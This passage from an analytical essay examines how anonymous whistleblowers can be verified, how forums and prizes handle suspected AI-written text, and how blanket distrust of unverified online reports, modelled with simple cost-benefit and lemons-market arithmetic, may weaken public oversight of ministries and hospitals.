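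H is a hash function, as with the clerk's notebook. The same person on the same site always gets the same pseudonym, so the site can detect a second account. Their pseudonym on another site is different, and nobody can work out s from a pseudonym. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that s belongs to a valid credential without revealing which one. The issuer knows who has a credential but not where they use it, and the site can tell that a user has a valid credential but not who they are.

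The Zurich team would have needed 34 people's credentials, which is a real obstacle, though people can sell or lend theirs. A site that accepts only one issuer lets that issuer shut people out, such as those without identity papers or those who refuse an iris scan. Accepting five issuers would be fairer, but it would weaken the obstacle by letting one person open five accounts.

Vouched, a company that sells identity checks, promotes a similar idea based on digital identity documents. Its chief executive, Peter Horadan, argues that these documents can prove that a user is human, or prove the user's age, without revealing a name or address. Mobile driving licences were available in 20 American states when he said so, and the European Union planned to introduce digital wallets in late 2026. The technology does permit this, but whether a user stays anonymous also depends on what the site asks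 for and keeps.

Small amounts of information can be enough to identify someone. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, carries a description of how Reddit checks ages through a firm called Persona. Reddit keeps only the user's verification status and birthdate, and Persona says it doesn't see what the user does on Reddit. That seems modest until the user is a clerk in a ministry with 2,000 employees. If their ages are spread evenly over 40 years, there are about 14,600 possible birthdates, and the chance that no colleague shares his is

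(1 − 1/14,600)^1,999 ≈ 87%

Any official who obtained the birthdate by court order could therefore probably find his name in the personnel files. Neowin's *Reddit is considering using FaceID and passkeys to prove you're a human* describes Reddit as a place where people blow the whistle, and notes that the human check isn't required across the whole site. But the trend is towards more identification. According to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026), the company plans to make people log in even to read, largely to curb scraping and automated traffic. A colleague who wanted to check whether the clerk's post is true would then need an account too.

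After all this, readers know only that a person wrote or approved the post, not that the author works at the ministry. Cryptography offers a partial solution. Most mail servers sign the messages they send, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that the author holds a message signed by the ministry's server without revealing the message or his address. The proof would place him among 2,000 people, which is more than a personhood credential can do. But a cleaner with a ministry email account could produce the same proof, and few forums would know how to use it.

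### Someone who knows the witness's name

The oldest method is for the witness to identify himself to a reporter in confidence. The clerk gives the reporter his name, his staff card and the signed photograph of the invoice. The reporter looks up the brother's company in the public register, compares the payment dates with the contract awards and asks the questions that exposed the fake delivery engineer. An editor usually learns the name too. The newspaper then reports the payments and attributes the information to a ministry employee who showed it invoices. Readers can rely on the newspaper, which has an address and a reputation to lose, without having to trust the clerk.

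A lawyer can also confirm that an anonymous witness is a real person. The SEC accepts anonymous tips, but a tipster who wants a reward must go through a lawyer, who has to check the client's identity document and certify having done so. The SEC doesn't learn who the client is until it is time to pay. A personhood credential gives a similar assurance, but a lawyer can also answer follow-up questions.

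An intermediary can also vouch for a recording. The International Bar Association's app eyeWitness to Atrocities stores each video with its time, place and hash and sends an encrypted copy to the organisation, which keeps it for use in court. The app doesn't ask for the user's name, so the organisation vouches for the file instead of the person. This works better for documenting a shelled street than a conversation in a ministry corridor.

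Of the four methods, only this one can show both that the clerk works where he says and that his evidence holds up, while keeping his name from the public. But his safety depends on other people's care. In 2017 the news site The Intercept sent the US government a leaked National Security Agency report to find out whether it was genuine. Investigators saw creases suggesting that someone had printed it, and found that six people had. One of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer, and she went to prison for the leak. A reporter who asked the clerk's ministry to confirm the invoice could set off a similar search.

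Readers can't inspect the intermediary's work, either. In 1981 the *Washington Post* returned a Pulitzer Prize after its reporter Janet Cooke admitted inventing an eight-year-old heroin addict. She had told her editors that identifying the boy would endanger her, and they hadn't insisted. Vouching is much safer when a second person at the newspaper knows the source's name, though that person could also accidentally reveal it.

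Many witnesses will never find an intermediary. A reporter who needs two weeks per source can vouch for about 25 a year and will pick those with the biggest stories, which might include the clerk's account of a deputy minister but may leave out the nurse's account of a ward. Lawyers cost money. In a country where the ministry's friends own the newspapers, telling a reporter may be riskier than posting anonymously. A local freelancer could take the story abroad, but many now have to pitch to editors who have stopped reading pitches from strangers.

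### Rules already written

Some institutions have written down how they will treat suspected AI use. Their rules differ most in what they do with a suspicion:

| Institution | AI use it permits | What happens to a suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Caine Prize, 2027 | Grammar and spelling tools | A published review process, with no detector scan unless the writer consents |
| English Wikipedia | Copyediting one's own text, some translation | A detector score alone is not enough to accuse anyone |
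| Hacker News | None in comments | Readers who suspect abuse email the moderators |
| EA Forum | Allowed | The site labels posts by their Pangram score |

The Caine Prize requires an AI declaration from publishers for every story they submit, and another from each shortlisted writer. Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026) adds that machine-written text is ineligible even after a person has rewritten it. AI translations are also ineligible, so a writer who works in Shona needs a human translator. A declaration won't stop a determined liar, and the Commonwealth finalists' assurances didn't stop people from accusing them, but it does give the prize clear grounds to withdraw an award. The consent rule has a larger gap because it binds the prize but not the press, so *The Atlantic* needed nobody's permission to scan "The Blue Fighter". Still, because the process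 is published, the next accused winner will know what evidence to bring.

Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing lists many stock phrases and formatting habits, but it warns editors not to rely only on detectors or too much on their own judgement. The page isn't official policy. A high detector score isn't enough to justify fast deletion of an article, which requires more objective signs. Many of the best clues on the list don't depend on style. A chatbot may leave "[Entertainer's Name]" unfilled, or cite a scientific paper by an identifier that leads to a different paper. A link carrying ChatGPT's tracking tag shows that somebody used the chatbot, but perhaps only to find the source. The article's public edit history can help show whether the chatbot also wrote the text.

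Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* says detectors should never be the only evidence for accusing someone. But in *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among forum operators, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years describes being wrongly accused over an article they had mostly written. The editor says complaints to Wikipedia's arbitrators and the foundation that runs the site got nowhere. This is one side of an unfinished dispute, but it shows that a rule about evidence does little for the accused if they have nobody to appeal to.

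Hacker News, a large discussion site for programmers, bans both AI-generated and AI-edited comments. AIToolly's *Hacker News Updates Guidelines* (2026) gives 11 March 2026 as the start date. The moderator who posts as dang said the ban on editing was meant to protect users who worried about their English, ran their comments through ChatGPT and then got abuse for it. Some members objected that honest users of grammar tools go unnoticed, and that the line is hard to draw. Dang agreed that moderators need to apply the rule with care.

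The site's older rule matters more for false accusations. Hacker News asks members not to post insinuations that others are shills or foreign agents, because this "degrades discussion and is usually mistaken", and to email any concerns to the moderators, who will look at the data. The rule doesn't mention AI, but the moderators have treated calling someone a bot as a new version of the same insult. Emailing them sends the suspicion to people who can see an account's history and spares the author a public accusation. The rule doesn't seem to have stopped the accusations. In December 2025, when embedding-shape asked in *Ask HN* whether to ban pasted chatbot answers, another regular complained of "commenters randomly accusing people" of using AI even when spelling mistakes made it obvious that they hadn't.

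In July, by contrast, the EA Forum (2026), the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, began trying automatic labels. It had previously asked authors to disclose AI use, but some who had barely used it confessed needlessly, while others posted generated text and claimed to have edited it heavily. The moderators had found Pangram remarkably accurate in such cases. Automatic labels treat everyone alike, but they may reduce readers' trust in authors somewhat, as similar labels did in the Airbnb experiment.

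The clerk could post from a throwaway account on Hacker News, which allows them for sensitive information. His colleagues might recognise his phrasing, though, and the easiest way to disguise it is to have a chatbot rewrite the post. Hacker News forbids that, and the EA Forum would probably label the post.

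## Does blanket distrust weaken the oversight of powerful institutions?

The clerk's post about the deputy minister may be accurate and still go nowhere, because many readers now treat every unverified online report as probably machine-made until its author proves otherwise. This norm, blanket distrust, plainly costs the clerk. It may also make ministries, hospitals and companies harder for the public to oversee. The argument for that has four steps:

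1. Outsiders learn of much institutional wrongdoing from witnesses, because nobody else saw it.
2. A witness's report has an effect only if somebody believes it enough to check it.
3. Blanket distrust lowers belief in true and false reports alike.
4. People therefore check fewer true reports, and the institutions those reports concern get away with more.

There is good evidence that tips expose more workplace fraud than auditors do. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) cites a study of 216 frauds at large American companies in which employees uncovered 17%, more than the SEC, the auditors or the media. Following up on a tip requires very little belief in it. A reporter who calls the ministry about a clerk's invoices only has to think the clerk might be right.

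### When a stranger's report is worth checking

Let p be the chance that a report is true, V the value of acting on a true one and C the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

p × V > C

If V were 10,000 and C were 100, the threshold would be 1%, so someone should check a report even if they think it is 98% likely to be false.

Suppose strangers send in 1,000 reports, of which 3% are true. Checking them all costs 100,000 and turns up 30 true reports worth 300,000, so checking is worthwhile when the chance that a report is true exceeds 1%. If distrust leads readers to estimate that chance at a quarter of its real value, or 0.75%, they check none, saving 100,000 but losing 300,000. The loss falls on people nobody knows, like the clerk. The same discount does no harm to a known insider whose reports are true 40% of the time, because readers still put the chance at 10%.

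Fake reports can reverse the result. If fabricators post so much that only 0.5% of strangers' reports are true, 1,000 reports will include five true ones, worth 50,000 in total, but checking all 1,000 will still cost 100,000. Readers are then right to ignore them all, although this means ignoring five honest witnesses.

The cut to a quarter is an assumption, and nobody has measured a cut that deep. In the Airbnb experiments, suspicion lowered a host's score by three to five points out of 100. A proportional cut of 5% would take the chance from 3% to 2.85% and change nothing. But those readers never doubted that the host existed, and a reader who thinks a chatbot invented the clerk could discount the story much more.

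A public post also needs only one reader to check it. If 200 people read it and each has an independent 2% chance of looking into it, there is a 98% chance that at least one will. If distrust cuts each reader's chance to 0.5%, the chance that someone checks is still 63%. For a post with 20 readers, the same cut lowers that chance from 33% to 10%. Distrust therefore does proportionally more damage to obscure posts, unless an early "ChatGPT wrote this" comment puts off all 200 readers of the more widely read post at once.

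### Whether suspicion separates true reports from false ones

Readers can also use suspicion to decide which reports to check. With the same figures, the results look like this:

| What checkers do with 1,000 reports | Net value if 3% are true | Net value if 0.5% are true |
|---|---|---|
| Check all of them | +200,000 | −50,000 |
| Ignore all of them | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore half, true and false alike | +100,000 | −25,000 |
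| Ignore 90% of the false ones and 20% of the true ones | +227,900 | about +30,000 |

Suspicion that mostly catches false reports gives the best result in both columns, even though it silences one honest witness in five. Suspicion that falls on everyone equally loses half the gain when strangers are worth hearing, and is worse than ignoring them all when they aren't. The argument against blanket distrust therefore depends on the words "true and false alike" in the third step, and doesn't apply to suspicion that falls mainly on false reports.

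Machine-sounding prose is a poor way to tell true reports from false ones, because honest people use chatbots too and many false reports don't look machine-made. In *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), the curl maintainer estimated that about 20% of that year's vulnerability reports were AI junk and about 5% were genuine. Deleting all the recognisable junk would have raised the share of genuine reports only from 5% to just over 6%. At the time, AI prose was a fairly reliable sign of junk at curl, but within a year it no longer indicated junk at all.

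Amazon reviewers who suspected AI authorship seemed to rely on better evidence when the book wasn't about AI. Dibia coded the main evidence they cited. In non-technical categories such as gardening, four of nine relied on signs of how the book was produced, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. In the categories about AI, only three of 20 did. One explanation is that a book about AI makes readers think of machine authorship, so they suspect it when the writing disappoints them. Another is that those books contain more machine text, which Dibia couldn't rule out. The counts are tiny, but if the first explanation is right, every widely reported hoax would increase suspicion of honest witnesses' posts as well as fake ones.

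### What false reports did in a laboratory

Mechtenberg and colleagues modeled the whole system in a game. In each round, one participant played an employer who could break the rules for gain, another played an employee who knew whether the employer had done so and could report it, and a third played a prosecutor who could pay to investigate. Some employees were unproductive, and their employers did better by dismissing them. One version of the game gave employees no protection from dismissal. Another protected anyone who filed a report, which gave unproductive employees a reason to invent one.

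| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unproductive employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
| Productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |

Employees also reported more of the real misconduct when they were protected, but employers did not misbehave any less. False reports had made prosecutors less willing to act.

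The prosecutors' caution was reasonable. Given the points at stake, a prosecutor who cared only about their own score gained by investigating only if a report was more than two-thirds likely to be true. That made investigating worthwhile at 71% but not at 58%. But the misconduct harmed somebody else, and prosecutors who shared money evenly with a stranger in a separate game were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate a report than those who kept it all. People who decide what to check use their own estimate of V, which may be much lower than the public's.

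This is evidence about fake reports diluting true ones, not about readers wrongly distrusting honest strangers. It also comes from a game, in which people lied to keep a job. But a third version of the game suggests a possible remedy. When employees received protection only if an investigation confirmed their reports, false reports were much rarer and employers misbehaved less than when every report brought protection.

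### Witnesses who expect disbelief

None of the figures so far include people who decide not to report. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models that decision for staff in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). If B is what the witness gains when managers uphold the report, P the punishment when they reject it and c the trouble of reporting, then speaking up is worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than

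(P + c) ÷ (B + P)

If a witness gains 10 when managers accept a report, loses 5 to punishment when they reject it, and loses 1 to the trouble of reporting either way, then reporting is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above 40%. A witness who is certain that managers will reject the report does better to stay silent, however small the punishment and trouble.

The philosopher Kristie Dotson described a related kind of silence, which she calls testimonial smothering, in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011). When a speaker sees that her audience is unwilling or unable to understand her, she says only what it can handle. In one of Dotson's examples, people may avoid mentioning domestic violence in African American communities to outsiders who would take it as proof that Black men are violent. Dotson's account requires that the testimony be risky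 to give, that the audience has shown it can't receive the testimony competently, and that this incompetence comes from "pernicious ignorance", a lasting ignorance that harms the speaker.

People who smother their testimony often trim it rather than withhold it. The nurse might write only that her ward is "often short-staffed", and leave out the thirty patients and the three nights a week because a suspicious reader would call precise figures invented. But an official could have checked those figures against the rota.

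The nurse's case may not meet Dotson's last condition. Readers who hear formal English as a chatbot's voice show a harmful ignorance of how many people write, but a reader who has seen a forum fill up with fakes is not ignorant. Lee (2021), in *Anticipatory Epistemic Injustice*, drops the requirement of an incompetent audience, so a person can suffer an injustice because she expects her testimony to go badly, even if her listeners would have believed her. This account easily covers the nurse, but it stretches the idea of injustice, since there may be nobody who did anything wrong. The effect on oversight is the same whoever is to blame, because the hospital's regulator never hears from her.

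Surveys of employees support the idea that people keep quiet when they expect nothing to come of speaking up. Gallup found that 43% of employees who had first-hand knowledge of unethical behaviour at work in the past year reported it. The main reasons for not reporting it included a belief that no action would follow (22%) and fear of retaliation (20%). In a survey by the training company TalentLMS, covered in HCAMag's *Report exposes hidden wave of workplace misconduct and weak accountability*, 56% of employees who stayed silent about misconduct thought speaking up would make no difference, and 36% feared retaliation. But in New Zealand, the Ombudsman (2026) reports that fear was the main reason people gave for not telling their employer, at 38%, up 13 points.

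These figures don't concern accusations of machine authorship, and employees who expect inaction don't necessarily expect disbelief. A manager may believe a complaint and still suppress it. In the TalentLMS survey, 62% of employees thought misconduct was more likely to go unpunished when the culprit was a leader or a top performer. To measure the effect of such accusations, researchers would have to ask witnesses directly whether fear of sounding like ChatGPT had kept them quiet.

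### How honest speakers leave

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how distrust can drive honest sellers out of a market. In its example, sellers of used cars know whether their car is good or a "lemon", but buyers don't, so buyers offer one price based on the average car. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car for sale then gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

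In Akerlof's worked example, the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so any car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides. At a price of 1, only cars with a quality below 1 come up for sale. Their average quality is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold.

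Readers who can't tell honest strangers from fabricators give them all the same amount of belief. When that belief falls, fabricators lose almost nothing, but a clerk who risks his job each time he posts about wrongdoing is likely to stop before they do. Witnesses with the most to lose are often close to the wrongdoing, so some of the best evidence may disappear first.

An unfair judgement can become accurate when honest witnesses leave. Of the 1,000 reports in the checking model, 30 were true. If readers underrate strangers and 21 of the 30 honest witnesses stop posting while everyone else continues, nine of the remaining 979 reports are true. That is 0.92%, below the 1% threshold. Readers were wrong to ignore strangers at first, but their distrust has driven away so many honest witnesses that the evidence now supports it. Akerlof counted this loss among the costs of dishonesty, writing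 that "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market."

Testimony differs from cars in ways that slow this down. Some witnesses speak from conscience whatever their chances of being believed, and a reporter can check a claim before relying on it, while Akerlof's buyers can't check a car before buying it.

Honest sellers can also lose out because too many goods compete for the same money, as the market for self-published novels shows. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues ran detection software on 14,419 genre-fiction titles sold on Amazon (*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, 2026). Books with no AI text lost the most ground in the genres where AI had spread furthest. But books with substantial AI text had a smaller share of sales than of the catalogue, so buyers weren't treating all books alike. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the damage to scale,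 because the number of selling books grew faster than the money spent on them. Honest witnesses could lose readers in the same way, even if everyone could spot the fakes.

Institutions can also lose confidence in honest reports through their own files. In Ercole's model, managers come and go, and each inherits a record that marks past reports as "unsubstantiated" without saying whether anyone investigated. Say a new manager thinks it equally likely that 40% or only 10% of the staff's reports are genuine, and assumes that half of the cases received a proper investigation. By Ercole's formula, each "unsubstantiated" file multiplies the odds of the better figure by

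(1 − 0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.84

After ten such files, the manager thinks the better figure has about a 15% chance of being right, down from 50%, even if predecessors threw out all ten unread. The next report then starts at a disadvantage. This decline happens only when managers change, because those who remember closing the cases themselves learn nothing from the files. An official who closes tips because they sound like ChatGPT would mislead a successor in the same way.

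### Distrust can improve checking

Defenders of blanket distrust can reply that it makes institutions develop better ways to check reports. Akerlof lists several safeguards that grew out of buyers' doubts, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. A newspaper that vouches for an anonymous source serves the same purpose as a brand. If distrust leads someone to invent a cheaper check, it also lowers the probability of truth at which a report is worth checking. At a cost of 50 instead of 100, even a report with a 0.75% chance of being true is worth checking.

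Asking a cheap follow-up question before any full check can do more than that. If each question costs 5, asking everyone in the worst case above, where five of 1,000 reports are true, costs 5,000. If four of the five honest witnesses and 50 of the 995 others answer well, full checks on those 54 cost 5,400 and find true reports worth 40,000, for a net gain of 29,600. If chatbots help 500 of the others answer convincingly, the same procedure loses 15,400. The questions therefore have to be ones that a fabricator can't easily answer, such as who else was on shift.

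This is a strong defence of verification, but blanket distrust puts the burden of proof on the witness. Instead of asking the nurse which ward she meant, as an official might, a distrustful reader waits for her to prove that she is human, which she may not be able to do safely. Akerlof also warned that the institutions that arise in response to uncertainty about quality tend to be large, so power can concentrate in them. If only a few newspapers, platforms and identity firms can make a stranger credible, a minister has only those few to pressure.

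Strangers' reports can be valuable even without proof. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, show mathematically that unverifiable reports may still limit corruption. They advise getting people to complain first and then increasing enforcement. They also argue that investigators should not respond to every report, since a boss whose office is inspected only after a complaint knows that somebody complained. Officials may therefore have good reason not to act on some true reports, but they can choose which ones at random, without judging how they are written.

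### Gullibility serves the powerful too

A powerful institution could easily deceive a public that believed every stranger. A hospital could answer a nurse's complaint about staffing with fifty invented colleagues who praise it. Ercole's model includes a less public tactic, in which colleagues file complaints against a whistleblower until managers see the whistleblower as the problem. In a similar case that did not involve AI, an employment tribunal found that the chairman and three directors of an NHS trust had conspired to remove a chief executive who had raised concerns about the board's conduct. Chatbots make it easier to produce complaints against a whistleblower.

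Treating every report as credible also takes up investigators' time. An agency that can check 100 reports will find about 40 true ones if it checks insiders who are right 40% of the time, and about three if it checks strangers. As long as it has enough good leads, it loses little by checking strangers last. If it doesn't put them last, a company with something to hide could benefit from burying true reports in fake tips.

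Both points are reasons to suspect unverified reports, whoever benefits from them. But blanket distrust applies only to unverified sources, and a hospital's press office has a verified account and a named spokesman. When readers discount the nurse along with her fifty invented colleagues, the hospital's official denial is the only account they don't discount. Institutions can also dismiss true reports as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

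### Distrust and silence before chatbots

Long before ChatGPT, many people kept quiet about wrongdoing, and many institutions ignored those who spoke up. Transparency International EU's *Fresh Eurobarometer on corruption underlines the poor state of whistleblower protection* (2017) reports that 68% of Europeans thought corruption was widespread and that people did not feel safe reporting it. In 2023 the figure was 70%, according to the European Commission's summary of its surveys. In 2022, only 15% of those who had experienced corruption had reported it. These figures measure opinions of institutions, not trust in strangers' posts, and they show that distrust was already high, not that trust was falling steeply.

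Ercole lists thirty years of NHS inquiries that repeatedly found the same pattern. At Mid Staffordshire, managers brushed aside warnings from nurses and junior doctors for years. At the Countess of Chester Hospital, executives made senior doctors who had reported a nurse over the deaths of newborn babies apologise to her in writing. Nobody doubted that these witnesses were real people, so greater trust that they were human would not have helped. In Ercole's account, managers who expect to leave soon have little reason to investigate, and colleagues stay silent because supporting a report exposes their own conduct to scrutiny.

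Existing distrust can make new distrust more damaging, though. To drop below the threshold in the checking model, a reader who gave strangers a 3% chance of being right would have to cut that estimate by more than two-thirds, while a reader who started at 1.2% would have to cut it by just over a sixth. Staff whose managers won't listen have often been able to tell the public instead. If strangers online dismiss the nurse's account as a chatbot's, the managers who ignored her have nothing more to fear from it.
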